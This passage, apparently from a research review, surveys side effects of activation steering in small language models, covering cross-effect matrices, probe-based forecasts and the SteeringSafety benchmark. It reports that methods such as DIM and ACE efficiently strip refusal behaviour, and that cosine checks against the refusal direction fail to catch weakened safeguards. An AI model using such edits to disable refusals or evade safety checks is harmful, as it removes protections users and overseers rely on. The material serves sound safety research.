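In one such search, a typical steering vector changed between a third and a half of the other behaviours. Most of these changes were modest, but the angle between two vectors predicted them poorly. In a separate set of safety tests, side effects were more often harmful than helpful.

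### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as showing initiative, adding humour, asking clarifying questions and refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer in each of three open models. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They steered with only those vectors, but measured all 67 behaviours each time.

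The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They filled in each cell like this:

1. Find the widest range of strengths, positive and negative, at which the model still writes coherent text.
2. Steer at five strengths across that range on 96 prompts, which cover six kinds of request such as coding and emotional support. Generate four answers per prompt at each strength.
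3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate the measured behaviour in every answer, usually from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the ratings as strength increases, then average the slopes over all prompts.
5. Multiply the average slope by the width of the range to get the total change in rating.

If the humour rating rises steadily from 1.5 at one end of the range to 1.9 at the other, the cell is +0.4. Ong and colleagues count a side effect as significant if the slopes are consistent enough across prompts, after a correction for testing thousands of cells:

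| Model | Significant side effects | Average per vector | Median size (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 22 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 32 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) | 33 | 0.25 |

In a small control, random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain these side effects. Some of them are large. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, the vector for explaining policies raised initiative by 1.09 points. The vectors also differ widely in how many other behaviours they affect. The one for initiative affected 36, while the one for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

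Many of the effects follow one pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones, which accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. But between 43 and 50 per cent of the significant effects are due more to other factors than to this pattern.

The ratings are only partly validated. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93), but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge met the researchers' own standard for only four. The models tested are also small, so the counts may not carry over to larger ones.

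### Asymmetric effects

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, the two effects have opposite signs like this. Most of these pairs passed a stricter test, including all 39 on Gemma-3-4B.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Let an activation contain two numbers, detail and hedging. The thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector is (0, 1). Suppose that hedging crowds out substance, so the answer's thoroughness is detail − 0.5 × hedging. Suppose also that a detailed answer has more claims to qualify, so its disclosure of uncertainty is hedging + 0.5 × detail. Adding each vector then gives:

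| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 |
| Uncertainty, (0, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

A side effect depends on how the rest of the network responds to each edit, but the cosine between the two vectors only compares the edits with each other. These vectors are at right angles, so a check based on their cosine would predict no side effects, regardless of that response.

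Ong and colleagues tested the cosine by leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its side effects from the others. The plain cosine explained between 1 and 19 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The best adjusted version reached 23 per cent, but identifying it required the measurements it was supposed to predict.

Any similarity measure gives the same value for A and B as for B and A, so it must get one sign wrong when steering A affects B in the opposite direction to how steering B affects A. That can't be the main problem, though, since about three-quarters or more of the mutually coupled pairs have matching signs. Another reason is that some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever one steers. The behaviour being measured alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of the effects, and the cosine doesn't include this information. The angle between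 two vectors also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for the same two attributes could be almost perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

A common safety check treats a steering vector as harmless if it has a low cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a vector for shorter answers can weaken a model's safeguards, although a small correction to the vector can remove much of the damage.

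### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts its rating from the later activation.
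4. Forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ, where vᵢ is the steering vector.

In the toy example, suppose W leaves activations unchanged. The probes are then (1, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for uncertainty, and the formula gives exactly the four numbers in the table, so the forecast can be asymmetric. It also requires far less data than the full matrix, which took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

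The researchers tested it on behaviours whose side effects it had never encountered. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, as a range over the three models:

| Method | New steered behaviour | New measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Adjusted (whitened) cosine | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Forecast | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
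| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

These scores cover the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could read reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecast scored only 0.16 to 0.30. Ong and colleagues call side effects largely predictable, which seems too strong for correlations this far below the limit.

The forecast is better at predicting the direction of an effect. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the same sign. But the plain cosine was correct for 66 to 75 per cent of its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant.

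The prediction method also misses most of the largest effects. The largest tenth of its predicted effects included only about a fifth of those actually in the largest tenth, although it got at least 90 per cent of their signs right. A list of the behaviours that are generally easiest to disturb identified large effects more reliably, but making it requires steering experiments.

The probes seem to be the weak point. Feeding them the real change in activations, instead of the change predicted by W, gave a clear improvement only on Gemma-3-12B. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation for new steered behaviours rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract. Similarly, in the emotion experiments, the best direction for detecting an attribute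 was often a poor one for changing it.

For now, the forecast could help someone decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Harm and benefit in safety tests

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) compares five steering methods on a narrower range of behaviours. Its benchmark, first released in September 2025, groups 18 datasets into nine categories: refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, reasoning, factual honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery. The main experiments steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias.

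Of the five methods, DIM removes a mean-difference direction by projection throughout the network. ACE is similar but acts at one layer, and sets the activation's component along the direction to its average over examples without the behaviour instead of to zero. CAA adds a mean-difference vector after the user's instruction. PCA adds the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

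Their measure of spillover is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target perspective:

Entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Suppose four such datasets change by −12, +4, +4 and 0 percentage points. The average of the squares is (144 + 16 + 16 + 0)/4 = 44, so entanglement is √44, or about 6.6 points. The ordinary average is −1, because the gains offset most of the loss. Squaring prevents this offsetting, but it also makes random variation add to the score instead of cancelling out.

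The later version of the benchmark separates harm from benefit. In the example, the harmful change contributes 144 of the 176 squared points, or 82 per cent, even though more datasets improved than got worse. In the real results, harmful changes made up 84.3 per cent of the squared total. Of the 990 changes, 515 (52 per cent) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. On average, the harmful changes were therefore roughly twice as large as the beneficial ones. The split leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

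The next table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over methods and models, with the harmful share in brackets:

| Behaviour steered | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Factual honesty | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12.9 (99%) | 9.7 (92%) | 6.6 (30%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Hallucination | 4.2 (62%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.1 (61%) | 1.1 (91%) |
| Bias | 3.7 (67%) | 3.4 (93%) | 3.1 (76%) | 0.8 (85%) |

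Steering against refusal has the largest side effects on other behaviours, and almost all of its effect on social behaviours is harmful. None of the edits changes reasoning much, so testing only reasoning would make them all look safe.

No method has the largest side effects in every case. ACE and DIM were by far the most effective at reducing refusals and had the highest ratio of effect to entanglement, but they consistently made social behaviours worse. For bias, LAT had a very good ratio on two models, mainly because it had little effect on any behaviour. Two methods with the same target can have opposite side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them.

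### Steering only on selected inputs

By default, Siu and colleagues reject any vector that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

Conditional steering drops the filter and steers a prompt only if the cosine between its activation and a reference direction falls on the chosen side of a threshold. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without the filter, and entanglement was close to the default. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

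The system did poorly on bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so it often steered when it shouldn't have. It also failed in some individual cases. For example, when Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting supplied text, the model still became more biased and worse at moral judgement.

These scores also leave out damage to the steered answers themselves. Entanglement covers only datasets outside the target, so a perfect selector, which would never steer on those, would have zero entanglement even if every steered answer had become less polite or less accurate. TruS has the same limitation, since its switch protects retain speakers but not the emotion or prosody of the speech it edits.

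### Choosing what to measure

On average, a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B changes about 22 of the 66 other behaviours. With 22 changed, someone who checks two of the 66 at random has a 44 per cent chance of finding no change (44/66 × 43/65). Even a behaviour that shows no change may have changed slightly, because Ong and colleagues' design could detect only changes of about 0.1 points or more. A claim that steering preserves an attribute should therefore state how the attribute was measured and the smallest change that measurement could have detected.

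Common benchmarks don't fill this gap. Shi and colleagues note that one combines the strength of the target concept with general answer quality but doesn't explicitly test other concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods on 15 measures and finds that side effects generally grow with the strength of the intended effect.

Side effects can also depend on the inputs. A mean-difference vector on Gemma-2-2B raised the target concept score by 0.31 points (out of 2) both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. But relevance to the question fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A test in English alone would have missed more than half of this damage. Speech steering carries a similar risk if it is tested on calm audiobook readings and then used on shouted or tearful speech.

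Perpendicular steering vectors still need to be tested for side effects on other behaviours. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that training vectors in sequence made them nearly perpendicular and allowed independent control of five personality traits, but this provides no evidence about other behaviours. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering became much weaker when trait vectors were made perpendicular. Kuli's anger vector likewise stopped working once everything it shared with the other emotions was removed.

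Training can protect behaviours more directly. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the network at the steering layer with a version trained to keep selected behaviours stable under steering. The protection carried over to new safety datasets, but someone still has to choose which behaviours to protect.

### Side effects that follow from the request

Many of these changes are arguably not faults. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for minimal answers lowered the rating for examples by 0.92 points, but minimal answers naturally contain fewer examples, and someone who asked for brevity has no reason to object. The dominant pattern in the matrix runs from elaborate to terse, which suggests that much of it consists of such expected changes.

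Ong and colleagues' data partly address the objection. They identified pairs of behaviours that almost never score high in the same ordinary answer, so increasing one should reduce the other. These pairs made up 12 to 17 per cent of the significant side effects, slightly less than their share of all pairs. Incompatibility therefore doesn't explain why side effects are so common. But the test doesn't cover behaviours that naturally increase together, such as thoroughness and giving examples.

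Comparing models also helps distinguish side effects from real consequences of the request, which should appear in every model. Steering models to contradict supplied text less often moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right, so at least one of these shifts must be a side effect.

Another option is to prompt the model for the same change. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with English prompts. A written instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11, while a trained steering method called RePS raised the concept score by 0.92 and lowered relevance by 0.48. Expressing the concept therefore did not require most of the relevance loss seen with RePS. On both models they tested, no activation-steering method had a stronger effect than their best prompting method without also having larger side effects overall.

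A predictable side effect can still be unwanted. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, by 18 per cent as much as it increased nervousness, and describes this as predictable because the two traits are correlated. It would still be a defect for a novelist who wants a nervous but careful character. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which making a model less likely to give in to unfounded objections can also make it less likely to change its answer for good reasons. Whether a side effect is acceptable depends on the purpose of the edit, so it's best to decide before running the tests, so that the results don't influence the decision.
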